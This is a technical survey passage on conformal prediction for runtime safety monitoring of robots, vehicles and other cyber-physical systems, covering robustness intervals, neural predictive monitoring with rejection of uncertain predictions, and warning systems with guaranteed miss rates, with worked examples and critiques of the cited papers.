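For formulas of the form "A and B", Cairoli and colleagues offer two ways to reuse existing monitors. One takes the union of the intervals for A and B. In general, this guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2δ, not 1 − δ as they state. Suppose a robot in a corridor comes too close to the left wall in 10% of runs and too close to the right wall in a different 10%, and each interval covers only the runs in which the robot keeps its distance from that wall. The robot then breaks the combined requirement in 20% of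 runs, and the union misses all of them. In the paper's main results, the union covered 91% to 94%, so this worst case did not arise.

The other method takes the smaller of the two intervals' lower ends and the smaller of their upper ends, then recalibrates on data for the combined formula. This keeps the guarantee and needs no training. On average, its intervals were 10% wider than the simulated range, slightly better than the 12.5% for networks trained on the combined formula. Neither method can turn a monitor for φ into one for "always φ".

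Cairoli and colleagues calibrate on independently sampled states, but a deployed monitor processes successive states of a single run. On 20-step test trajectories, the intervals followed the robustness values well but were sometimes slightly too narrow or too wide.

### Coverage when violations are rare

If only 5% of runs violate the requirement, intervals with 95% coverage could miss every violation. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, address this by calibrating separately on runs with positive and negative robustness. The prediction region then contains the true robustness for at least a fraction 1 − δ of violating runs, so the monitor classifies at most a fraction δ of them as safe. This still does not bound the chance that a run classified as safe violates the requirement.

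The protection can involve a large trade-off. The table shows shares of test states at δ = 0.1. "Wrongly safe" means that the monitor classified a state as safe although more than 5% of its futures violated the requirement.

| Model | Wrongly safe, one calibration | Uncertain, one calibration | Wrongly safe, separate calibration | Uncertain, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
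| Four heated rooms, room 2 | 3.75% | 0.25% | 0% | 27.25% |
| Three moving agents | 4% | 27% | 0.5% | 60% |
| Four genes, gene 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For the third gene, violations were so rare that the interval became infinite, which made the monitor useless. For anaesthesia and the heated room, the trade-off looks worthwhile if a person can check the uncertain cases.

In the journal paper, the network's own intervals for anaesthesia covered 98.2% of outcomes, and calibration made them 29% narrower. Its intervals for one gene covered only 84.2%, and calibration raised this to 89.7%. Calibrating on only the ten states nearest to the current one narrowed the anaesthesia intervals by another quarter. The same procedure can predict time robustness, which measures how far a run could shift in time before the verdict on the specification changes, and so indicates how close a failure is.

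### Several possible futures

GenQPM, the multi-modal monitor of Cairoli and colleagues, calibrates a separate robustness interval for each mode, or course of action. A diffusion model generates many trajectories from the current state, and a classifier sorts them by mode. For each mode, the monitor computes the trajectories' robustness values, uses quantiles of those values as the interval's endpoints, and corrects the interval with calibration runs of the same mode.

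The diffusion model predicts trajectories rather than robustness values, so it doesn't depend on the formula. When the requirement changes, the monitor evaluates the new formula on trajectories it has already generated, then recalibrates. This removes the main drawback of the 2022 method.

The researchers compared the total width of the intervals with that of a single interval for all modes, at δ = 0.1:

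| Scenario | Single interval | Intervals per mode |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with three resting levels | 23.20 | 10.80 |
| Junction, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 |
| Junction, distance to another car | 10.02 | 11.86 |
| Junction with car and pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite |

Separate intervals cut the width by about half when the modes lead to clearly different robustness values, but don't reduce it when the values overlap, as with the distance to the other car. In the room with obstacles, the agent rarely took two of the four routes, so there was too little calibration data for them. With a perfect classifier, coverage within single modes ranged from 86.2% to 99.7%, and a few modes were somewhat below the 90% target.

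Engineers can also look at the generated trajectories that violate the formula to see what might go wrong. These trajectories are only illustrations, because the guarantee covers the robustness values and not the trajectories themselves.

### Requirements that change during operation

Hoxha and colleagues study a monitor that must handle new formulas without retraining. It checks requirements about the recent past, such as "at least 0.3 m from every obstacle during the last four steps", so it does not predict future states. Its uncertainty comes from estimating distances and speeds from images.

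The two designs being compared differ in the same way as the indirect and direct methods. The rolling monitor estimates seven predicate values at each step, stores them, subtracts a margin from each, and then applies the formula. The other design estimates 70 temporal values directly from the images: the "always" and "eventually" values of each predicate over five time windows. It then subtracts the margin.

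One calibration can cover every formula that combines these 70 values with "and" and "or". The score of a case is the largest of the 70 overestimates after each is divided by a fixed scale. With probability at least 1 − δ, all 70 lower bounds hold at once. Because "and" takes a minimum and "or" takes a maximum, combining the lower bounds in the same way as the values gives a valid lower bound for any such formula. The paper also proves that no smaller set of quantities is enough, because each of the 70 values is itself a formula that someone might ask about.

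For a single formula, the monitor can compute a smaller margin from stored calibration errors, using only the values in the formula. The experimental results use these smaller margins. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, a robot had to keep clear of what was in front of it, and always did. The table gives the share of time steps that each monitor certified at δ = 0.1, alongside a baseline that applies a union bound across all predicates and time steps.

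| Window reaches back | 70 temporal values | Rolling monitor | Union-bound baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 98.9% | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| 4 steps | 96.7% | 95.8% | 55.9% |
| 16 steps | 87.4% | 60.0% | 36.2% |

All three use the same image encoder, so this comparison is better evidence than the F-16 study for calibrating after the temporal operators instead of before them. The advantage grows with the window because the rolling monitor's margin has to cover the worst error in the window, and a longer window contains more errors.

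These figures describe a bound that holds at one randomly chosen time per episode. For continuous monitoring, an engineer would rather have a bound that holds at all times simultaneously. This requires scoring each episode by its worst moment, which lowers the certified share for the four-step window from 96.7% to 49.8%. The ranking also reversed on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where, for the same requirement and window, the rolling monitor certified 75.4% of time steps under the stronger guarantee and the other design certified 64.1%. Lindemann and colleagues' guarantees also hold at one fixed time t, so a certificate renewed at every step needs the same correction.

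### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods at δ = 0.05 for a formula that spans 200 steps.

| Method | Fewest calibration cases | Work for a new formula | What it shows about a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 19 runs | recompute C | one value for the whole formula |
| Indirect with union bound | 3,999 runs | none | lowest value of each predicate at each step |
| Quantile regression | 19 cases, plus large training sets | retrain and recalibrate | a range that adapts to the state |
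| GenQPM | 19 runs per mode | recalibrate | a range for each course of action |
| 70 temporal values (past only) | 19 episodes | none within the family | lowest value of each temporal part |

The direct method is the sensible default when the requirement is fixed and the number of real runs is limited. Quantile regression is worth the extra work when a good simulator exists and uncertainty varies strongly between states. The indirect method suits a robot whose requirements change often, preferably with one score per run instead of the union bound.

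An engineer can also run both methods on the same model and calibration runs, using the direct method to certify runs and the indirect method to find the weak point of any run that isn't certified. If either method may certify a run, the probability that a run is certified but violates the specification can reach 2δ, so each method should run at δ/2 to keep the total at or below δ.

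## Neural reachability predictions and the rejection of uncertain ones

A program that decides when to hand over to an emergency controller may need only a yes-or-no answer about whether the system could reach an unsafe state from its current state within the next few seconds, rather than a robustness value. A model checker can provide this answer by searching a mathematical model of the system for a path to an unsafe state or proving that none exists, but it is usually too slow to run during operation. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), Phan, Paoletti and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the model checker's answers. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring* (2019), Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues added conformal p-values and a rule for rejecting doubtful predictions.

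### Learning from a model checker

Both papers deal with hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, such as a cruise controller that switches between accelerating and braking. The researchers sample many states and label each one "unsafe" if some path from it reaches an unsafe state within the time limit, and "safe" otherwise. For the robot on the dry floor, the label follows from the stopping distance. A state is unsafe if the robot is closer to the wall than 0.3 + v²/8 metres (0.8 m at 2 m/s), even if the robot immediately brakes as hard as it can. A helicopter model with 29 variables has no such simple formula, so a network is useful there.

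If the model allows only one future from each state, a single simulation determines the label. If it allows several, the researchers use the solver dReal to try to prove that no path reaches an unsafe state. If that fails, they try to prove that some path does, and if both attempts fail, they label the state unsafe. Phan and colleagues never encountered a state where both attempts failed. Cairoli and colleagues explain in their 2023 tutorial that other tools need more care. For example, some tools only search for a dangerous path, and finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

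*Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) reports that labeling each state with dReal took about 0.9 s for a cruise controller and 2.4 s for three connected water tanks, while the network and its uncertainty check together took about 2 ms.

Without rejecting any predictions, the 2018 networks classified 99.25% to 99.98% of test states correctly on six systems. Unsafe states that the network classified as safe made up at most 0.33% of all test states. If 5% of states were unsafe, a rate of 0.33% would mean that the network missed about one unsafe state in 15.

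### A p-value for each answer

Conformal prediction tests both possible answers. The monitor tentatively gives the new state the label "safe", computes the nonconformity score and its conformal p-value, and then repeats this for "unsafe". (The papers break ties at random, which makes little difference here.) Two numbers summarise the result:

- **Confidence** is one minus the smaller p-value. It is high when at least one answer fits the calibration data badly.
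- **Credibility** is the larger p-value. It is low when neither answer fits.

The prediction region at level δ contains every label whose p-value exceeds δ, so it can contain both labels, one or none.

Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training state with the tentative label, and there are 999 calibration states. A robot 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s is close to training states of both kinds. A robot at 3 m/s is far from all of them if the training data stopped at 2 m/s. The p-values might be:

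| State | "Safe" | "Unsafe" | Confidence | Credibility | Region at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (2 m/s) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 75% | 30% | both labels |
| Unfamiliar (3 m/s) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 99% | 2% | empty |

The unfamiliar state has the higher confidence, so a monitor also needs to check credibility. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) computes p-values from a nearest-neighbour score of predicted aircraft states, and its monitor missed dangers at a rate below the theoretical bound.

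### Why confidence is not the chance of being right

Neural predictive monitoring uses a different score, which is one minus the likelihood that the network assigns to the tentative label. The two likelihoods add up to one, so if the network outputs 0.6 for "safe", the scores are 0.4 for "safe" and 0.6 for "unsafe". A calibration state has a score above 0.5 exactly when the network misclassified it.

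Suppose the network misclassified five of 999 calibration states, and that nine of the calibration scores are at least 0.4 and two are at least 0.6. The p-values for the new state are then 10/1,000 for "safe" and 3/1,000 for "unsafe". Its confidence is 99.7%, although the network's output was close to even. No state can have a confidence below 99.4%, because the less likely label always scores at least 0.5, and only five calibration scores are 0.5 or more. The networks in the 2019 experiments were 99.2% to 99.8% accurate, so their confidence values could hardly fall below 99% either.

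The example shows that confidence is not the probability that the prediction is correct, although the 2019 paper informally describes it that way. The network misclassified three of the seven calibration states with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so predictions for such states are wrong about 43% of the time, at a confidence above 99%. The conformal guarantee applies to a region whose δ the engineer fixes in advance, and *A tutorial on conformal prediction* attaches the probability 1 − δ to a set of labels. Confidence instead corresponds to a δ chosen after computing the p-values.

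The region's guarantee is valid but weak here. At δ = 0.05, the region never contains both labels, because the smaller p-value is at most 0.6%. It contains either the predicted label or nothing, and it is empty for at most 5% of states on average. An engineer who rejects every prediction with a credibility of 5% or less can therefore bound the number of rejections, but not the number of errors among the accepted predictions.

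Credibility also loses its original meaning with this score. Confidence and credibility both depend only on the larger of the network's two likelihoods, and both rise with it. An unfamiliar state with an output of 0.6 therefore gets the same values as an ambiguous state with that output. If the output for an unfamiliar state is 0.999, both values are high and the prediction looks reliable. This can easily happen because, as the 2021 paper notes, an ordinary network behaves almost randomly where it had no training data.

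The same paper favors conformal measures, arguing that raw likelihoods are overconfident and detect errors poorly. But with two labels and pooled calibration scores, the p-values rank states the same way as the raw likelihoods, apart from ties, so any advantage must come from where the rejection threshold is set.

### Learning when to reject

The 2019 method learns its thresholds from the errors on the calibration set:

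1. For each calibration state, compute confidence and credibility from the other calibration scores.
2. Mark the states where the network missed a danger and, separately, those where it gave a false alarm.
3. For each kind of error, train one support vector classifier on confidence and another on credibility. A support vector classifier looks for the boundary that separates two groups with the widest margin. For a single number, this boundary is a threshold.
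4. During operation, reject a prediction if its confidence is below the higher of the two confidence thresholds or its credibility is below the higher of the two credibility thresholds.

Because errors are rare, a classifier that never rejected anything would be right more than 99% of the time. The researchers therefore weight the two kinds of mistake differently. With q calibration states, n errors and a strictness setting r, overlooking an error counts r²(q − n)/n times as much as rejecting a correct prediction. For 6,000 states, 10 missed dangers and r = 1, the factor is 599. Doubling r for missed dangers quadruples the factor but also leads to more rejections.

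Bortolussi and colleagues call these thresholds optimal but only sketch a proof. A support vector classifier minimises a penalty based on the margin, not the probability of a wrong decision. No theorem bounds the share of errors that the rule accepts.

In 2021, Bortolussi and colleagues applied conformal prediction to the rejection rule, using calibration states not used to train it. The region for each prediction then contains "error", "no error" or both. Under a strategy they call "risky", they rejected a prediction only if its region contained "error" alone, which reduced rejections. This strategy doesn't bound missed errors, because it accepts a wrong prediction whenever the region contains both answers. Rejecting every prediction whose region contains "error" would accept at most a fraction δ of the errors, provided the data are exchangeable and calibration is done separately for errors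 and correct predictions.

### Results and active learning

The first experiments covered five simulated systems, with 10,000 test states each. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each. The table gives averages over five training runs, before and after one round of active learning, in which the researchers retrained the network on states that were difficult for it.

| System | Errors before | Rejected before | Errors after | Rejected after |
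|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 41.8 | 5.68% | 8.2 | 1.16% |
| Artificial pancreas | 51.2 | 6.23% | 10.8 | 1.02% |
| Helicopter | 82.0 | 9.88% | 22.8 | 2.74% |
| Water tanks | 18.2 | 5.97% | 3.8 | 0.70% |
| Cruise controller | 15.2 | 3.46% | 3.8 | 0.51% |

On the 50,000 test states, the rule missed an average of 2.0 of 208.4 errors before active learning and 1.4 of 49.4 afterwards. Most rejections were unnecessary, since only about one rejected prediction in 15 was wrong before active learning and one in 13 afterwards. Active learning lowered the average rejection rate from 6.2% to 1.2%. At ten predictions per second, rejections would go from one every 1.6 seconds to one every eight seconds. In a real run, rejections would probably cluster when the system is near the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

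The researchers needed active learning partly because credibility was unstable. Nearly all calibration scores of an accurate network are close to zero, so a tiny change in its output can change a state's credibility a lot. When they retrained a network on the same data, the credibility values changed noticeably, and the rule rejected many correct predictions. They therefore first sampled 100,000 states, labelled the rejected ones, and temporarily added them to the calibration set to get a more stable rule. They then used this rule to search another 200,000 states, labelled those it rejected, and divided them between the training and calibration sets. (The helicopter needed larger samples.) Finally, they retrained the network and the thresholds. This took between ten minutes and about two and a quarter hours per system.

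Adding the same number of randomly chosen states helped much less: it left 160.8 errors, and the rejection rate stayed between 3.9% and 7.2%. The 2021 paper also compared the method with Bayesian neural networks, which derive uncertainty from a distribution over the network's weights. Before active learning, the conformal version detected 99.5% of errors on average across six systems, while two Bayesian versions detected 86% and 95%.

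Active learning breaks the conformal guarantee, which requires calibration and test states to be exchangeable. It adds selected states to the calibration set, while the test states still come from the original distribution. The 2019 paper mistakenly states that the guarantee survives because the new training and calibration states come from the same selection process. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, acknowledge that the guarantee is lost. In their tests, coverage at the nominal 95% level still rose to about 97% or more for most systems. They credit the better network, but the difficult states added to the calibration set probably contributed too, because their large scores raise the p-values of all other states. An engineer could restore the prediction region's guarantee by using the difficult states only for training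 and drawing a fresh calibration set from the original distribution.

### Rare dangers and successive states

Rare unsafe states need their own calibration, as rare violations did for robustness intervals. The 2021 journal paper and the 2023 tutorial both describe label-conditional calibration, which compares a tentative label only with calibration states that have this label. Suppose 19 of the 999 calibration states are unsafe, and the two scores of at least 0.6 both belong to them. For the state with an output of 0.6 for "safe", the pooled p-value of "unsafe" was 0.003, so the region at δ = 0.05 excluded "unsafe". The label-conditional p-value is (2 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.15, so the region now includes it. The 95% coverage then holds for unsafe states separately.

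This requires at least 19 unsafe examples for δ = 0.05. Phan and colleagues generate them by simulating the system backwards in time from unsafe states. The guarantee applies to unsafe states sampled this way, which may differ from those that occur in operation.

Cairoli and colleagues tested how much the dependence between successive states of a run matters, using overlapping windows from long runs of six simulated systems observed through noisy sensors. Coverage stayed between 93.4% and 95.9%, close to the nominal 95%. The rejection rule did worse. It rejected up to 32% of predictions, and for one system it detected only 82% of errors.

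They conclude that the guarantee holds in practice, while Cairoli and colleagues write in their tutorial that sequential data require adapted methods. That caution seems justified. The test windows came from 1,000 runs that started in the same way as the calibration runs, so average coverage near 95% is unsurprising. The average could hide a few runs in which most regions miss the true state, and a robot on one of those runs would not benefit from good coverage on the others.

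### What to do after a rejection

The 2021 journal paper mentions two ways to handle a rejected prediction: switching to a failsafe mode or running the model checker to get the answer. The model checker takes 0.9 to 2.4 s per state, which is too slow for a robot that needs half a second to stop, though it could suit a slow process such as blood-sugar control. The usual choice is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when the monitor predicts danger. A cautious design also switches to that controller when a prediction is rejected. The rejection rate then matters, because every unnecessary rejection interrupts the robot's task.

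### When the labels come from the wrong model

Everything so far measures agreement with the model checker or simulator, and both use a model of the system. If that model is wrong, the network learns wrong answers, which are then counted as correct during calibration.

When the robot is 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, the dry-floor model labels the state safe, because the limit at that speed is 0.8 m. On the wet floor, the robot crosses the 0.3 m line after 0.45 s of full braking. The network receives only distance and speed, both of which have ordinary values here, so its output is the same as on a dry floor. If that output is close to 1 for "safe", confidence and credibility are high and the monitor accepts the prediction. Even if the monitor rejected the prediction, a fallback controller that engineers verified with the same dry-floor model might also fail.

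The rejection rate can reveal changes that affect the network's inputs. Cairoli and colleagues raised the variance of the sensor noise on the water tanks from 0.01 to 0.25. Accuracy and error detection fell, but the rejection rate rose. The researchers suggest treating such a rise as a sign of an anomaly. The wet floor does not raise the rejection rate while the robot cruises.

One remedy is to make the uncertain property an input. Phan and colleagues train classifiers that take the system's parameters along with its state, so one network covers a range of parameter values. With braking strength as a third input, the network could learn that a distance of 1 m at a speed of 2 m/s is safe if the robot can brake at 4 m/s² and unsafe if it can brake at only 2 m/s². The robot would have to estimate its braking strength while driving, for instance from the one-step prediction error in a short brake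 test. This works only for changes the engineer anticipated, so a separate alarm on prediction errors is still necessary.

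## Warning systems with a guaranteed false-negative rate

For a driver or a shield, the most important figure is often the false-negative rate, or miss rate, which is the share of dangerous situations in which the program gives no warning. Alarms based on one-step errors bound only false alarms, and the learned rejection rule of neural predictive monitoring has no bound on the errors it accepts. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) bounds the miss rate itself. Its method compares each new forecast only with past cases that turned out unsafe, which makes it label-conditional calibration for a single label.

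### From a forecast to a warning

The engineer first chooses a true safety score, which is low in danger, and a limit below which a situation counts as unsafe. For the robot, the score could be its smallest distance from the wall during a run, with a limit of 0.3 m. This score becomes available only after the run. To warn in time, the program needs a surrogate score that it can compute from the dynamics model's forecast, such as the smallest predicted distance. The algorithm works as follows:

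1. Collect forecasts together with what actually happened, and keep the M cases that turned out unsafe.
2. Compute the surrogate score of each of these M forecasts.
3. For a new forecast, count how many of the M scores are lower than the new one, breaking ties at random. Call this number N.
4. Compute q = (N + 1)/(M + 1). Warn if q ≤ 1 − δ, and otherwise stay silent.

The program therefore stays silent only when a forecast looks safer than nearly all the forecasts that preceded danger.

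The proof is again a counting argument. Suppose the new situation is unsafe and exchangeable with the M unsafe examples. Its rank N + 1 is then equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to M + 1. The program misses the danger if the rank exceeds (1 − δ)(M + 1), and fewer than δ(M + 1) + 1 ranks do. Dividing by M + 1 gives

P(no warning, given unsafe) ≤ δ + 1/(M + 1).

The extra term comes from rounding. Luo and colleagues subtract 1/(M + 1) from the target false-negative rate and run the algorithm with the remainder as δ. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) instead rounds down the number of ranks at which the program may stay silent, which is slightly less cautious. With 39 unsafe examples and a 5% target, this rule allows silence at two of the 40 ranks, while the subtraction allows silence at only one.

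### Thirty dangerous examples

With M = 30 and a 5% target, the algorithm runs at δ = 0.05 − 1/31, or about 0.018. It warns whenever the new score's rank is at most 30.45, so it gives no warning only when the new score exceeds all 30 earlier ones. For an unsafe case, this happens with probability 1/31, or about 3.2%. If the largest predicted distance among the robot's 30 unsafe runs was 0.42 m, the algorithm warns whenever the model predicts the robot will come within 0.42 m of the wall.

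The 3.2% is an average over calibration sets. If the cases are independent, the true miss rate varies from set to set according to a Beta distribution, as coverage did. It exceeds 5% exactly when none of the 30 scores falls among the highest-scoring 5% of unsafe cases, which has probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

An engineer who wants 95% confidence in the actual threshold needs more examples. Luo and colleagues calculate how many with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed rate can differ from the true one. Even if the threshold catches every example, the engineer needs about 599 of them, from ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²).

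That figure overstates the difference between the two guarantees, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for small error rates. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) chooses the threshold from the exact probabilities of the ranks. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the minimum sample size for this approach, which here is ln 0.05/ln 0.95, rounded up to 59 examples.

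| Guarantee of a miss rate of at most 5% | Fewest unsafe examples |
|---|---|
| Average over calibration sets | 19 (20 with the subtraction) |
| Actual threshold, 95% confidence, exact ranks | 59 |
| Actual threshold, 95% confidence, Hoeffding | about 599 |

Luo and colleagues argue that the average guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may be less reassuring to a company with many cars. Suppose a fleet uses one threshold calibrated on 30 examples and meets 1,000 dangerous situations. The expected number of misses is 32, but about 4% of calibration sets produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 10%, which means more than 100 expected misses. Collecting 59 examples instead of 30 would avoid most of that risk for what seems a modest amount of extra effort.

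The average guarantee has the advantage of holding even when new situations depend on each other, as successive moments of one drive do, as long as each one is exchangeable with the calibration cases.

### Too few examples

Luo and colleagues also prove that having little data limits any such system. If a warning rule uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of δ, its false-positive rate (the share of safe situations that trigger a warning) is at least 1 − (1 + M)δ.

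To see why, consider a rule that warns regardless of the score with probability 1 − γ and otherwise decides by the score's rank. An unsafe case has any given rank with probability 1/(M + 1), so if there is even one rank at which the rule gives no warning, the miss rate is at least γ/(M + 1). Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most δ therefore requires γ ≤ (M + 1)δ. Safe situations trigger a warning with probability at least 1 − γ, and therefore at least 1 − (M + 1)δ, which gives the limit.

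At δ = 5%, a system with four unsafe examples has to warn in at least 75% of safe situations, and one with nine examples in at least 50%. This minimum falls to zero at 19 examples. Luo and colleagues found in experiments that about 1.5/δ − 1 examples, or 29 at 5%, were enough for a low false-positive rate. Engineers who can't collect that many failures can calibrate on successful runs, but this bounds false alarms instead of misses.

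### Driver alerts and robot grasps

The driver-alert study used Trajectron++, an existing neural network that predicts the paths of road users. The safety score was the distance to another road user, scaled so that road users ahead of or behind the car counted as closer than those beside it. The data came from two collections of recorded drives, nuScenes (952 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore) and a Lyft collection (about 16,000 25-second scenes). The researchers drew one trajectory from each scene to keep the cases exchangeable, and repeated each experiment with 100 random splits of the data.

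With 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical bound. The false-positive rate on nuScenes was well below 1%, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The nuScenes calibration split contained only 105 scenes, and about half or more counted as unsafe, so the unsafe category must have included a lot of ordinary traffic. The false-positive rate is also based on only about a hundred distinct safe scenes.

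Luo and colleagues also report that the miss rate varied little between splits, and conclude that users need not worry much about many warnings failing together. For Lyft at a 6% target, the variance was 0.0014, which gives a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. That is large compared with 6%, and about what independent cases would produce with some 50 unsafe examples on each side of the split. But the researchers had removed most of the dependence by taking one trajectory per scene, so the test couldn't show whether warnings fail together within a scene.

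The grasping study used a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will pick up an object successfully, with the predicted probability of success as the surrogate score. On simulated grasps, the results were:

| Target miss rate | Observed miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common failures are. If 100 of 1,000 grasps fail, the 5% setting gives 95 correct warnings and 99 false ones, while the 10% setting gives 90 correct warnings and 36 false ones. The miss-rate guarantee doesn't depend on how common failures are, because the threshold is calculated from unsafe examples alone. Engineers can therefore seek out dangerous situations when they collect data, as long as those situations resemble the ones the robot will encounter.

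Like marginal coverage, the guarantee can hide a high miss rate for one kind of danger. Sandireddy applied the same calibration to two neural networks that detect fire and smoke in camera images. Both met a 5% false-negative target overall, but they missed more than 8% of images that showed smoke without fire. This is a serious weakness in an early-warning system because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. Lowering the target to 1% raised the false-positive rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9%, depending on the network and the scoring rule. Some fires had a score of zero, so only a system that always warns would catch them.

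### A worse model and a changed world

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the dynamics model. If every prediction for the robot were 0.5 m too large, in calibration and in use, the threshold would also rise by 0.5 m, and the program would give the same warnings. Irregular errors lead to more false alarms, but not to more misses. If the model had predicted a distance of 0.9 m for just one of the 30 unsafe runs, the program would have to warn at every prediction up to 0.9 m, including those for many safe runs.

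Luo and colleagues confirmed this by mixing random noise into the grasping network's scores. The miss rate stayed within its bound at every noise level, but the false-positive rate rose with the amount of noise and was between 90% and 95% when the scores were only noise.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) found the same effect on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a shield stopped the movement if a latent world model predicted a spill. One model used only a camera, which can't show whether the bottle is full. The other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The researchers calibrated each shield on 50 spills with a target miss rate of 12%. The camera-only shield then had to stop the arm at a predicted spill probability of 2%, while the other didn't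 have to until 24%.

| Model | Full bottles spilled | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 50 trials, so 14% is consistent with the 12% target. Calibration made both shields about equally safe, but the camera-only shield blocked most of the harmless movements.

A change after calibration can cause misses because the threshold doesn't adjust to it. When the robot starts braking 1.2 m from the wall on the wet floor, the dry-floor model predicts that it will come no closer than 0.70 m. This is above the threshold of 0.42 m, so the program gives no warning, and the robot comes within 0.20 m of the wall. If the same half-metre error had been present in every calibration run, the threshold would have accounted for it. Luo and colleagues suggest recalibrating after such a change, since a few dozen examples are enough,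 but for this robot those examples would have to be dangerous runs on a wet floor.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, account for changes between calibration and deployment in the bound. They simulated an aircraft that taxis along a runway and estimates its position with a neural network trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates became unreliable and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. Their monitor is meant to trigger a fallback controller no later than the first excessive estimation error. They bound its miss rate by δ + 1/(M + 1) plus the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions at the time of that error. This distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions, so a distance of 0.1 adds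 ten percentage points to the bound.

This distance can be greater than zero even in the same weather, because a different controller collected the calibration data. Sinha and colleagues therefore collect the data with the same controller and fallback. During collection, a supervisor that knows the true position triggers the fallback at the first excessive error. They prove that the extra term is then zero if the distribution of environments stays the same.

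### Unsafe in the absence of a warning

Luo and colleagues define a situation as unsafe if it would become dangerous if no warning were given. Without this condition, a successful warning would count as a false alarm, because the driver brakes and avoids the danger.

The definition makes the miss rate hard to check once the system is in use. Suppose 100 situations would become dangerous without a warning, and the system warns in 95 of them. Drivers prevent an accident in 90 of these, so the records show five accidents with a warning and five without. The apparent miss rate is 50%, although the true rate is 5%, and the 90 prevented accidents look like false alarms. Recalibrating on the ten recorded accidents would raise the threshold, because half of their scores would lie above the old one, and the system would then warn more often than necessary.

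The calibration data therefore have to come from runs without warnings. The recorded drives in the study meet this condition, but their drivers were presumably paying attention and prevented many dangers. A distracted driver may face different dangers. For minor failures, such as a dropped object, the engineer can hide the program's warnings while it runs. For serious failures, a simulator is the obvious choice. Luo and colleagues leave the effect of the warnings on later behaviour to future work.

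### Learning from a person who stops the flight

The method described so far needs a formula for danger. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a person who watches simulated quadcopter flights and stops a flight when it looks unsafe. The last state of each stopped flight becomes an example of danger. During later flights, the program warns if the current state is within a distance r of any example.

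To find r, the researchers measure the distance from each unsafe example to its nearest neighbour among the others, and take the distance of rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉. The miss rate stays at or below δ without held-out data, even though using the same examples to define the dangerous region and to calibrate it would normally make the threshold too low. Full conformal prediction would count the new state as a possible neighbour of each example, which can only shorten the distances, so leaving it out can only make r larger. A refined score subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

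The program checks every state of a flight but needs only one calibration example per unsafe flight. At most a fraction δ of unsafe flights have no warning at their last state, and these include every unsafe flight with no warning at all. Checking earlier states can therefore only reduce misses, although each check can also raise a false alarm.

In one simulation, a controller with no information about the obstacles in a room crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 crashes as examples and δ = 0.2, none of 50 test flights with the warning system collided. In another simulation, a neural network steered through a gate using camera images, and one of the researchers stopped 45 of 200 flights. The average miss rate stayed below δ with all four image compression methods tested. Simple linear compression caused fewer false alarms than a large pretrained image model.

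When all 25 example crashes came from flights that started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the example flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target for every mixture of starting points tested. For the guarantee to hold, the examples need to include each kind of failure, but they don't need to match the proportions in the test flights.

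Feldman and colleagues also used the warning to trigger a backup controller that steers towards a recorded safe flight. At δ = 0.1, this reduced the collision rate from 52% to 14% in 50 simulated flights. The rate would be at most 0.1 × 52%, or 5.2%, if the backup always succeeded, so it evidently failed sometimes. Rates in a larger comparison were close to this estimate. Forbidding the controller to enter the flagged region worked less well, with a collision rate of 32%. Those flights crashed into the corners of obstacles, just outside the region. The constraint had changed where crashes happened, so the old examples no longer represented the new ones. The backup doesn't change a flight until the first warning, so the calibration still applies up to that point.

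For tests with a real quadcopter, a researcher flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights as unsafe. To reduce this share to about 5%, the team set δ to 0.05/0.52, or 0.096. In 30 real flights over six routes, the quadcopter flew higher above a table and around a ladder instead of through it. Its states still sometimes entered the flagged region, which the team attributes to differences between the simulator and reality.

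### Warning a test pilot in advance

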